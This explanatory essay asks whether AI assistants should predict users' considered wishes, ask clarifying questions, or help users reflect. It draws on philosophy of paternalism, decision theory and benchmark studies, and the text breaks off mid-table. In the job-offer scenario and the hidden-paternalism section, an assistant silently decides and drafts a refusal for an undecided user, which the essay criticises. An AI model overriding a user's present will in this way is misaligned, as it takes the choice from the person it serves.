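# Asking Users and Helping Them Reflect Instead of Predicting What They Would Want

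## What is the difference between predicting, asking and helping a user reflect?

An AI assistant is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools such as email and files, that carries out requests in ordinary language. Most requests leave something out, and some come from people who have not yet decided what they want. Developers therefore expect an assistant to do more than follow the literal words. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to go beyond specific instructions and understand human intentions and values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the comparable document for the Claude models, lists the goals behind a request and the user's long-term wellbeing alongside the user's immediate desires.

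A considered wish, which philosophers call an idealized preference, is what a person would want about a matter after informed, unhurried reflection. An assistant can try to serve a considered wish in three ways. It can predict, which means estimating the wish from evidence and acting on the estimate without asking. It can ask a clarifying question about what the user already means or wants. Or it can offer reflection support, which means giving questions, tradeoffs or prompts that help the user form or revise a wish and leave the decision to the user.

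### The job offer

Ruth has an offer of a better-paid job in another city. Her partner, Tom, wants to stay where they are. The evening before the deadline, she forwards the offer to her assistant and types, "Please answer this for me." The assistant has access to her mail and a year of past conversations.

Suppose the assistant predicts what Ruth would want. The record shows that she has complained about her manager since the spring and has looked at flats in the other city. It also shows that she turned down a transfer two years ago because of Tom, and later told a friend she was glad she had. The assistant estimates that she would decline on reflection, and drafts a warm refusal.

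An assistant that asks sends back one line: does she want to accept, decline or negotiate? Ruth picks one and gets the matching letter.

With reflection support, the assistant helps Ruth weigh the salary and the work against Tom's wish to stay. It points out that the offer doesn't mention remote working and that she could ask the employer for another week, and it asks which decision she would find harder to live with a few years from now. The assistant writes to the employer only once Ruth has decided, perhaps after talking to Tom.

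*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes an existing system that works by prediction, DAWN, which infers people's motivations from their ordinary computer use and generates actions based on those inferences. The paper also mentions a more collaborative design, in which users edit the proposed output or give the system an initial idea to refine.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over something an AI has produced does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out. Prediction can therefore do harm even if Ruth can edit the draft before it goes out. When she sees a finished refusal, she may only fix the tone, because to take the decision back she first has to notice that the AI has already decided to refuse.

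### Unstated wishes and unformed wishes

Suppose Ruth decided at the weekend to decline. Tom knows, and she just wants to be spared writing the letter. The assistant lacks only a piece of information that Ruth has and did not type. Now suppose instead that she sent the assistant the same message, word for word, but has gone back and forth for ten days and forwarded the email partly to be rid of it. She cannot tell the assistant what she wants, because she has not formed a wish yet.

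When users leave a wish unstated, their request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out or blurs something the assistant needs in order to do what they intend. OpenAI (2025) gave an example in an earlier edition of its Model Spec, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The user knew they wanted to keep the files but hadn't said so. OpenAI wanted the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Many gaps in requests are small enough for the assistant to guess. In Anthropic's examples, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content. Anthropic wants the assistant to ask for clarification only when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

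Clarifying questions work much less well when the user hasn't yet formed a wish, because they assume the user already has an answer. If the assistant asks the undecided Ruth whether she wants to accept, decline or negotiate, she may reply that she doesn't know. Or she may pick one to get it over with, which is worse, because the assistant could mistake her answer for a decision. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people form preferences in new contexts through reflection and rarely have them beforehand, though whether people have considered wishes at all before somebody asks is disputed. Its proposed method uses a language model to help people reflect on their values and put them into words, so that an AI agent can act on them.

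*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar view by considering hard choices, where neither option seems better but the two don't seem equal either. It argues that a good assistant helps the person make as informed a choice as possible and stays agnostic about the result, rather than pretending to know which option is better. This suits the undecided Ruth, but it would irritate the Ruth who decided at the weekend and only wanted four polite sentences.

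The assistant is also predicting different things in the two cases. When Ruth has a wish but hasn't stated it, the assistant is estimating something she can confirm or correct at a glance. When she hasn't yet formed the wish, it is forecasting what she would conclude after deliberating, and she can check that forecast only by deliberating.

Users have often decided some parts of a question but not others. Ruth might be sure that she wants the job and have no view on when to start. The assistant can find out what she has decided fairly easily by asking a short clarifying question, provided that it accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer.

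### Why aim at a considered wish?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as other things an assistant could aim at. These differ in Ruth's case. Her instruction was to answer an email. Her revealed preferences, which an observer infers from her choices and clicks, favour moving, because she looked at all those flat listings. Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew, for example, whether the employer allows three days a week at home. The paper reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are too weak a guide, because preferences can be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Adaptive preferences are those that have narrowed to fit what seems available.

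The reasons for looking past a literal request are ordinary. Ruth is in a hurry, because it is late and the deadline is tomorrow. She also lacks a fact about remote working that might solve half the problem. And her willpower may fail, so that she gives more weight to an argument with Tom this evening than to the next ten years. People know this about themselves and sometimes plan around it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin suggests that we might agree to a rule forcing us to wear seat belts because we know how readily we discount future benefits. Anthropic applies a related test when it accepts dependence on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection.

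The philosopher Peter Railton made the underlying idea precise in *Moral Realism* (1986). He notes that wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of consideration, so wanting something isn't enough to make it part of one's good. He then imagines A+, a version of an actual person A who has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, circumstances and history. On this full-information account of a person's good, something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that A+ would want A to have if A+ were in A's actual situation. The account doesn't simply use what A+ wants for himself because A+ and A have different needs. A+ already knows everything and has no use for more information, while A may need it badly.

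Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Two details of Railton's account make it hard for an assistant to play the part of A+. First, Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie depends on facts about his constitution and situation, not on A+'s advice, which follows from those facts. An assistant can therefore estimate what Ruth-Plus would say only as well as it knows the facts about Ruth, and many of those are not in her mailbox. Second, Railton allows for ties, in which A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing. If Ruth's choice is a tie, Ruth-Plus has no verdict that would support a confident draft in either direction.

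The verdict of full reflection also has to reach the actual person. Railton suggests that someone who became vividly convinced that full reflection would not support a desire would presumably count this against acting on it. But Ruth would not become convinced just by finding a refusal in her drafts folder. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what my fully informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by the information that self could reliably convey to me. If this is right, an assistant cannot simply skip explaining the verdict to the user.

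A considered wish is less demanding than the advice of A+, because it requires informed, unhurried reflection rather than omniscience. Ruth could do that kind of reflection reasonably well in two weeks. Her problem also differs from Lonnie's in the milk case. He wants to feel better and is wrong about how to do it, whereas she has to decide how much a career should count against a partner's wishes, and more facts may narrow that question without answering it.

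### The charge of hidden paternalism

Paternalism is acting for a person's own good against, or without regard to, that person's present will. Under Dworkin's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party acts paternalistically toward another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or promote their interests, values or good. Interference can be paternalistic even if the person never objected, because someone who is unaware of it has not consented.

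An assistant that acts on predicted considered wishes is open to the charge that it practises paternalism in disguise. The argument runs as follows.

1. The assistant overrides the user's present wish, or acts before the user has formed one.
2. It justifies this by appeal to a more reflective self, whom the user cannot inspect or question.
3. It calls the result the user's own will.
4. So it acts paternalistically, under a description that takes away the usual grounds for protest.

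The disguise makes this worse than the open kind. If a doctor announces that he knows best, the patient can at least reply that the decision is not his to make. When Ruth objects to the refusal letter, she can be told that she would agree if she thought about it properly, and any further objection can be taken as proof that she hasn't thought enough.

The argument applies only when Ruth says "accept" and the assistant drafts a reply that stalls for time, or when she hasn't settled on what she wants and the assistant decides for her. An assistant that guesses how she likes to sign her letters doesn't override her wishes. If she had decided over the weekend to decline and the assistant guessed this, it may have been lucky, but its guess matched a decision she had already made.

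The most favourable case for prediction comes from medical ethics. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes external paternalism, which measures a person's judgment against society's values or the interferer's, from internal paternalism, which measures it against what the person would judge under suitable conditions. Ben-Moshe holds that the internal kind is easier to justify, especially when the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating. The leading example is Mr. R., a rider paralysed from the neck down by a fall. A few days later he asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator, though two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse for the sake of who Mr. R. really is.

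Ben-Moshe attaches strict conditions to this defence. The doctors, or someone close to the patient, must know him well, deliberate with him at length and be wary of passing off their own values as his. If Mr. R. still wants to die after extended discussion, they should concede that this may be what he really values. An assistant that silently drafts Ruth's refusal meets hardly any of these conditions. Even when they are met, Ben-Moshe still classes the interference as paternalism, which counts against describing it as simply carrying out the person's will.

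What Dworkin calls weak paternalism doesn't help much either, because it interferes only with means that would defeat a person's own ends. Taking away Lonnie's milk would qualify, but Ruth's ends are themselves in question.

People who build and write about these systems see the danger. *Behavior Latticing* warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which masks the subjective judgments behind them. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and leaves the question open. The current Model Spec could lead an assistant to handle Ruth's email either way. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI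 wants models to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and also to use memories and other context to understand what people intend.

Asking seems to answer the charge of paternalism because Ruth's present wish stands unless she changes it, so the argument has no starting point. Her present self answers, and she can give her reasons or take them back. If the letter is sent as her will, that is because she said what it should contain. Helping her reflect extends this answer to wishes she hasn't yet formed. If she thinks the matter through and comes to accept what her more reflective self would recommend, she consents to it, and according to Ben-Moshe, paternalism is then no longer at issue. Her deliberate choice may also have an authority that even an accurate prediction of it would lack.

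This answer may burden the user. Ruth asked for a letter, and late in the evening she has questions to deal with instead. The questions may also influence what she wants. "Accept, decline or negotiate?" leaves out asking for another week, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that any design can shape what people come to want. Railton noted a version of this problem in 1986, writing that merely reflecting on our preferences tends to affect the ones we express.

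## When is a question worth asking?

Ruth would gladly answer a question that saves her from sending the wrong letter, but she wouldn't want to be asked how to sign it. According to decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, an assistant should ask when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. Microsoft researchers built this rule into office software in the 1990s, and other researchers now apply it to assistants that run on language models.

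### Horvitz's principles and LookOut

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the machine may take the next step, including asking the other a question. Horvitz's *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007) gives the example of a flight-booking program that asks which city the user wants and lets the user interrupt to add a side trip.

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) lists twelve principles for building these systems. The first is that automation should offer something users can't get as easily by hand. The next four, which concern uncertainty, are that the system should allow for the chance that it may be wrong about the user's goal, time its offers to suit the user's attention, weigh harms and benefits before acting, and ask users about important uncertainties, taking into account the risk of bothering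 them needlessly. Another four assume that the system will sometimes guess wrong. Users should be able to start and stop it quickly and refine its results easily, bad guesses should do little harm, and the system should do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly. The last three are that it should behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that tools for exploring data through charts used only a narrow subset of these principles. It predicts that more of the principles will matter as people delegate more control.

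Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for scheduling meetings from Microsoft's email program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that this user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or went ahead. When it went ahead, it found a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If the message didn't point to a particular day, LookOut showed the whole week instead of picking one.

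In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked its question aloud. Busy users could ignore it, and it would make an apologetic gesture and disappear after a wait that depended on the estimated probability that they wanted help. Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those.

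### Two thresholds

Let G stand for the user having a certain goal, such as scheduling a meeting, and let p be the probability of G given what the system has observed. The system can act (A), do nothing (not A) or open a dialog (D). Each option has one utility, a number for how good the outcome is, if the user has the goal and another if not. Its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

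- acting: p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)
- doing nothing: p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)
- asking: p × u(D, G) + (1 − p) × u(D, not G)

Horvitz's rule is to take whichever option has the highest expected utility. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| | User has the goal | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Acting is then worth p, doing nothing is worth 0.9 − 0.7p, and asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1p. If the system could not ask, it would act whenever p was above 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. Asking beats doing nothing when 0.7 + 0.1p exceeds 0.9 − 0.7p, which is when p is above 0.25. Acting beats asking when p exceeds 0.7 + 0.1p, which is when p is above 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. So the system should do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.78, and act above that. At p = 0.5, for instance, acting is worth 0.5, doing nothing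 0.55 and asking 0.75.

Suppose the user is on the phone and finds interruptions more annoying, so that both utilities of asking fall by 0.15. The band in which the system should ask shrinks to between 0.44 and 0.61. If both utilities fall by a little over 0.22 instead, the band disappears and the system returns to the single threshold of 0.53.

The other utilities change with context too. Horvitz notes that a rushed user loses more when the system fails to help. If u(not A, G) drops from 0.2 to 0, asking becomes worthwhile at p = 0.20 instead of 0.25. A larger screen makes an unwanted calendar window less annoying. If that raises u(A, not G) from 0 to 0.3, the system can act without asking once p reaches about 0.67.

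LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly, which gave them some control over how often it interrupted them. Horvitz reports no trial comparing how well people scheduled meetings with and without LookOut, so the support for the thresholds is mainly the reasoning behind them.

### The value of information

In the table, the utility of asking is a given, but it can also be calculated from what the system would do with the answer. The value of information is how much better the expected outcome is if one acts after learning the answer instead of acting now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, which dates from the early 1960s, to assistants built on language models. The assistant makes the following calculation for each question it might ask.

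1. Find the best action on present beliefs and its expected utility.
2. For each possible answer, update the beliefs and find the best action again.
3. Average the expected utilities from step 2, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
4. Subtract the result of step 1. The difference is the question's value of information.
5. Subtract the cost of asking.

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, as long as that value is positive. Otherwise it acts.

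The table's utilities fit this scheme. If the user always answers truthfully and the system then does the right thing, the outcome is worth 1 or 0.9. Asking the question subtracts 0.2, which gives the table's 0.8 and 0.7. The thresholds, 0.25 and 0.78, are where the value of information is exactly 0.2.

An answer has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said. Expected information gain, a common alternative for choosing questions, doesn't account for this because it measures only how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty. Suppose Ruth has asked for a refusal letter that gives no reasons. The assistant might be very unsure whether the rent or Tom's wishes decided the matter, so asking would yield a lot of information, but the letter would be the same either way.

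Information gain can also rank useful questions in the wrong order. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves this for a program choosing which of two computations to run when both need the same amount of compute, and the same mathematics applies to questions. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether Ruth prefers "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", and thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants to accept the job after all. Asking about the sign-off yields one bit, while asking about the decision yields only 0.47 bits because the assistant is already fairly sure. If the wrong decision does 1 unit of harm and the wrong sign-off does 0.01, asking about the sign-off prevents an expected loss of 0.005 and asking about the decision prevents 0.1. Ranking by information gain therefore puts the sign-off question first, although it is worth a twentieth as much. The proof shows that this ratio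 can be arbitrarily small.

Confidence thresholds have a similar weakness. An assistant that asks until it is 90% sure will require the same certainty for a parlour game as for a diagnosis. Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two language models from 2025. One task was a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and identifying a patient's disease earned 10. The others were predicting which flight a user would choose and shopping from a vague request. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini in the guessing game, when each question deducted 0.05 points, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best competing method.

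When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, however, it scored −0.96, whereas an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain, so the loss suggests that the model overestimated how useful some answers would be. Dong and colleagues also found the models' stated probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals, which matters because the formula weighs the stakes correctly only if its probabilities are accurate.

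People follow a similar rule without calculating. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the bartender didn't know whether the customer wanted a cocktail or a soft drink, participants tended to list all the drinks if there were four, but to ask the customer first if there were eight. In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction, such as to fetch a pot from one of several cabinets or break down a door with a sledgehammer.

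Participants rated asking about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when there was some uncertainty than when there was none, but going from two possible actions to three did not raise the rating further. Making errors more serious had a smaller effect, about 4 points. The experiments did not vary how burdensome asking was, so they cannot show how people weigh that burden.

### Acting first and being corrected

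Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to move Friday's call to Monday, and her calendar shows two calls on Friday. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to her meaning the call with her manager and 0.4 to the call with the new employer. Moving the right call is worth 10. Moving the wrong one is worth −20, because somebody receives a confusing notice and she has to apologise. Asking a question subtracts 1.

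If the assistant moves the more likely call without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it asks first, it will certainly move the right call, so the expected value is 10 − 1 = 9.

Now suppose the calendar holds back its notices until Ruth has seen the change. If the assistant moves the wrong call, she tells it so and it moves the other one. Correcting it is a burden that takes 2 off the value of the result. Acting first is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 2), or 9.2, slightly more than asking, because Ruth would have to answer a question every time but only has to correct the assistant when it guesses wrong. When corrections fully repair the mistake, acting first is better if the probability of error times the burden of a correction is less than the burden of a question. Here the expected burden of correction is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, and the burden of a question is 1.

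But this advantage depends on Ruth noticing the error. If she misses even one wrong move in fifty and the notice goes out, the value of acting first falls to just under 9, and asking is better again. The same is true of the finished refusal in her drafts folder.

### Assistance games

Both examples concern a single decision. An assistance game models a whole interaction, in which a robot tries to help a human whose goal it does not know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the framework. The game scores both players by the human's reward function, a formula for how good each outcome is for the human, but only the human knows this function at the start.

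The robot has a reason to ask because it shares the human's reward. It gets no reward for finishing quickly or sticking to its first guess if the human ends up worse off. Asking is one of its possible actions, and it can value a question by how much better it will serve the human afterwards, so it doesn't need a separate instruction to ask when it is uncertain.

The human has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who acts as if working alone can do worse in the joint game than one who acts to inform the robot. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found such teaching in the solutions they computed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where the robot interprets the human's actions as lessons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the human also has to consider the robot's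 current beliefs, because they influence what it will do next.

Solving these games exactly is very hard. Malik and colleagues reduced the computation exponentially by using the assumption that the human knows everything relevant, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated interactions. An assistant has to approximate the solution in ordinary conversation, where a goal can be anything a sentence can describe.

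### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an approximation for language models called REVOIR. It needs no extra training. At each turn a language model plays several roles:

1. It proposes interpretations of what the user might want, written as ordinary sentences, and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become weights that add up to 1 and serve as the assistant's belief about the user's intent.
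2. It drafts several clarifying questions. For each one it imagines a user with each of the proposed intents and simulates the reply.
3. It updates the belief after each simulated reply, works out what it would then do, and scores the result against the possible intents. The weighted average, less the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
4. It drafts an action on its present belief and scores that in the same way. If the user can correct it afterwards, it also simulates the corrections, and adds the value of acting again once it has them, less their cost.
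5. It asks if asking has the higher value and acts otherwise. After an answer or a correction, it starts again.

Information gain is a special case of REVOIR's rule. The rule becomes one of reducing uncertainty if the assistant is rewarded only for certainty about the user's intent, asking questions carries no penalty, and the assistant learns nothing from its actions.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may stop when no single question is worth asking, even if asking two together would be worthwhile.

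### Ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. One is about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the answer depends on whether the user means the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and was given the intended meaning. It also scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

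Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several other policies:

- answering directly, without asking anything
- ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model writes out a thought before each step but never calculates what a question is worth
- a vote among several ReAct runs
- REIGN, a copy of REVOIR that pursues information gain
- asking until uncertainty falls below a fixed level
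- a model fine-tuned, meaning given further training, to ask clarifying questions

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.49 when answering directly, and a model that had seen the reference answer scored 0.62, so questions had little room to help. With the largest word budget, REVOIR scored 0.55 with 5.6 questions, while REIGN scored 0.54 with 9.1. Voting among twenty ReAct runs scored 0.56 but required processing more than three times as much text as REVOIR. Counting the stakes mainly reduced the number of questions and did much less to improve the answers.

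The difference was clearer when users could correct a wrong answer. At the same budget, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, so it took up less of the user's attention overall. REIGN still asked 8.5 questions and also received 1.7 corrections. Because REVOIR calculated the value of a correction, it acted first more often, as in the example of Ruth's calls.

More reasoning did not have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. They think the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question as they first understood it, rather than to check that understanding.

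However, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when allowed to reason a little, did better by answering directly than with any of the policies that asked questions. It gave long answers covering several interpretations, such as listing the Santas of five different productions, and the scoring did not penalise length. This approach, like listing all four drinks, can work well for trivia, but not when an assistant has to choose one action, such as accepting or declining a job.

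### Cooking breakfast

In the second test, ADAPT, an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated house with more than 230 objects. The user has preferences the agent can't see, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of those preferences the agent satisfies. REVOIR ran on Llama-3.1-70B and had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas the other policies could ask while cooking. In the table, "known users" are simulated people who appeared in the training data or examples, and "new users" are those who didn't.

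| Policy | Known users: satisfied | Questions | New users: satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 2.3 | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 9.8 | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 2.0 | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 | 65.5% | 0 |

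REVOIR with examples satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56% is the fairer figure because, for known users, the examples in the prompt included the user being served. Without examples, REVOIR performed about as well as the policy that always asks, but asked 2 questions instead of 22.

The ask-or-act rule explains only part of these results, which come from a version of REVOIR that estimates the probability of each preference separately. Another version used the same rule but formed beliefs about whole sets of preferences at once. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. An assistant that calculates the value of its questions also needs good estimates of what the user might want.

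All the users in both tests were simulated. For CondAmbigQA, nine people from the researchers' university checked samples of the conversations. They agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer would have satisfied them in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so the simulated user was harder to please than they were. When they preferred one of two answers, the automatic judge ranked the pair the same way in 41 of 57 cases. These results modestly support the scoring, but they do not show how well REVOIR would work with people who have to answer its questions themselves.

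### What the calculation assumes

These methods assume that the user already has a fixed intent. In an assistance game, the human knows the reward function from the start, and in REVOIR's tests the researchers supplied the intent before the conversation began. This assumption fits if Ruth decided at the weekend to decline. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one at all. If Ruth is still undecided, she may not have one for this choice.

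To test how REVOIR copes with inattentive users, the researchers had the simulated user sometimes reply, "Not sure, whatever you think is right." REVOIR held up well, but the researchers assumed that the user had an intent and the reply merely hid it, whereas the same reply from Ruth, who is undecided, would be accurate.

The calculation also needs a penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty and call modelling mental effort an open problem. On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR bases the penalty on word count, and in the main runs questions under 100 words carry none. Tsvilodub and colleagues mention other drawbacks of asking, such as delay and looking incompetent to a superior. Only measurements on real users can supply these figures, and a wrong figure moves the thresholds just as the phone call did.

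Finally, the methods assume that answering a question reveals the user's intent without changing it. Leaving aside the burden of asking, acting on an answer is provably no worse on average than acting without one. But the proof covers only questions that change what the assistant knows without changing how good each action is. If being asked "accept, decline or negotiate?" makes Ruth more inclined to negotiate, the assistant has judged the question's value using a preference she no longer holds after answering.

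## How well do current language models judge when to ask?

Unlike REVOIR, a language model in ordinary use doesn't work out how valuable a question would be before it replies. Whether it asks depends mostly on what its training rewarded, which has usually been answering immediately.

### Why models guess

Chat models learn partly from raters, who compare two replies to the same request. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the preferred one. Suppose the request is Ruth's "Please answer this for me". One reply is a polished letter declining, and the other asks whether she wants to accept, decline or negotiate. Because the rater doesn't know what Ruth wants and never sees the letter the question would have led to, the first reply looks like finished work and the second looks like a delay.

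In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a shopping game that scores both asking and guessing. A customer in a shop full of jackets asks, "What size is that jacket?" The model can name a jacket, scoring 1 if it is the right one and −1 if not, or lose 0.1 points to ask about something like the brand or the price. When two jackets are still possible, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that distinguishes them and then answering scores 0.9. But if only the first reply is scored, the guess averages 0 and the question gets −0.1.

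In 2025, researchers developed a remedy that scores a reply by the turns that follow it. Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated how the conversation would continue after each reply and used the results to decide which reply to prefer. CollabLLM, by Wu, Galley and colleagues, rewards a reply for its effects on simulated later turns. If the simulations include one Ruth who wants to accept, one who wants to decline and one who wants to negotiate, the question is useful to all three and the refusal only to the one who wants to decline.

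### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. They asked each model to answer the questions and, separately, to say whether each one was ambiguous. GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions, but when told to answer them, it asked for clarification only 0.3% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate, for example, fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

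Saying that the models "know" when a question is ambiguous overstates their ability. GPT-4.1 also called about 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. It isn't surprising that the models rarely asked, since they date from 2025 or earlier and the prompt told them to answer directly. Su and Cardie suspect that models learn not to reveal ambiguity they detect when doing so doesn't earn a high rating, but their experiment doesn't test this.

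Whether a model should ask also depends on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both films has a reason to ask which one the user means, but one that knows only the 2016 film has no reason to ask and will confidently answer Johansson.

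Tang and colleagues test which answers are available to a model by having it list the possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and then answer those questions from scratch. They count an answer as available if the model reliably gives it again. Larger models tended to have more of the valid answers available, but even the strongest lacked many of them. So as models learn more, they have reason to ask about more requests.

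### Well-cited answers to the wrong question

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of these agents. It found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final query contained information missing from the first. The missing information was most often scope, such as a period or a population, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer.

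Wen and colleagues then removed details of these kinds from queries in three benchmarks or made them vaguer, for example by changing "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers". They gave both versions to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents most often answered as if nothing was missing. When they noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

Removing a scope limit or a technical term from a query made the agents' reports cover less of what the full query asked for, and removing several details at once reduced coverage further. The cited sources still supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so checking the citations is unlikely to reveal that a report answers a different question.

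Reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than the others in three of four conditions, but this doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps the agents missed may have been mild, and that a plausible guess was good enough for them.

### Unclear goals and unclear constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. They wrote each task in seven versions. One was complete, and the other six left something either ambiguous or missing:

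- the goal
- the context, such as which data source to use
- the constraints, such as which files the agent must not open

Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run is completed if the agent did the work, compliant if the agent broke none of the complete version's constraints, and successful if it is both.

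| What the request lacks | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Successful if users had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
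| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

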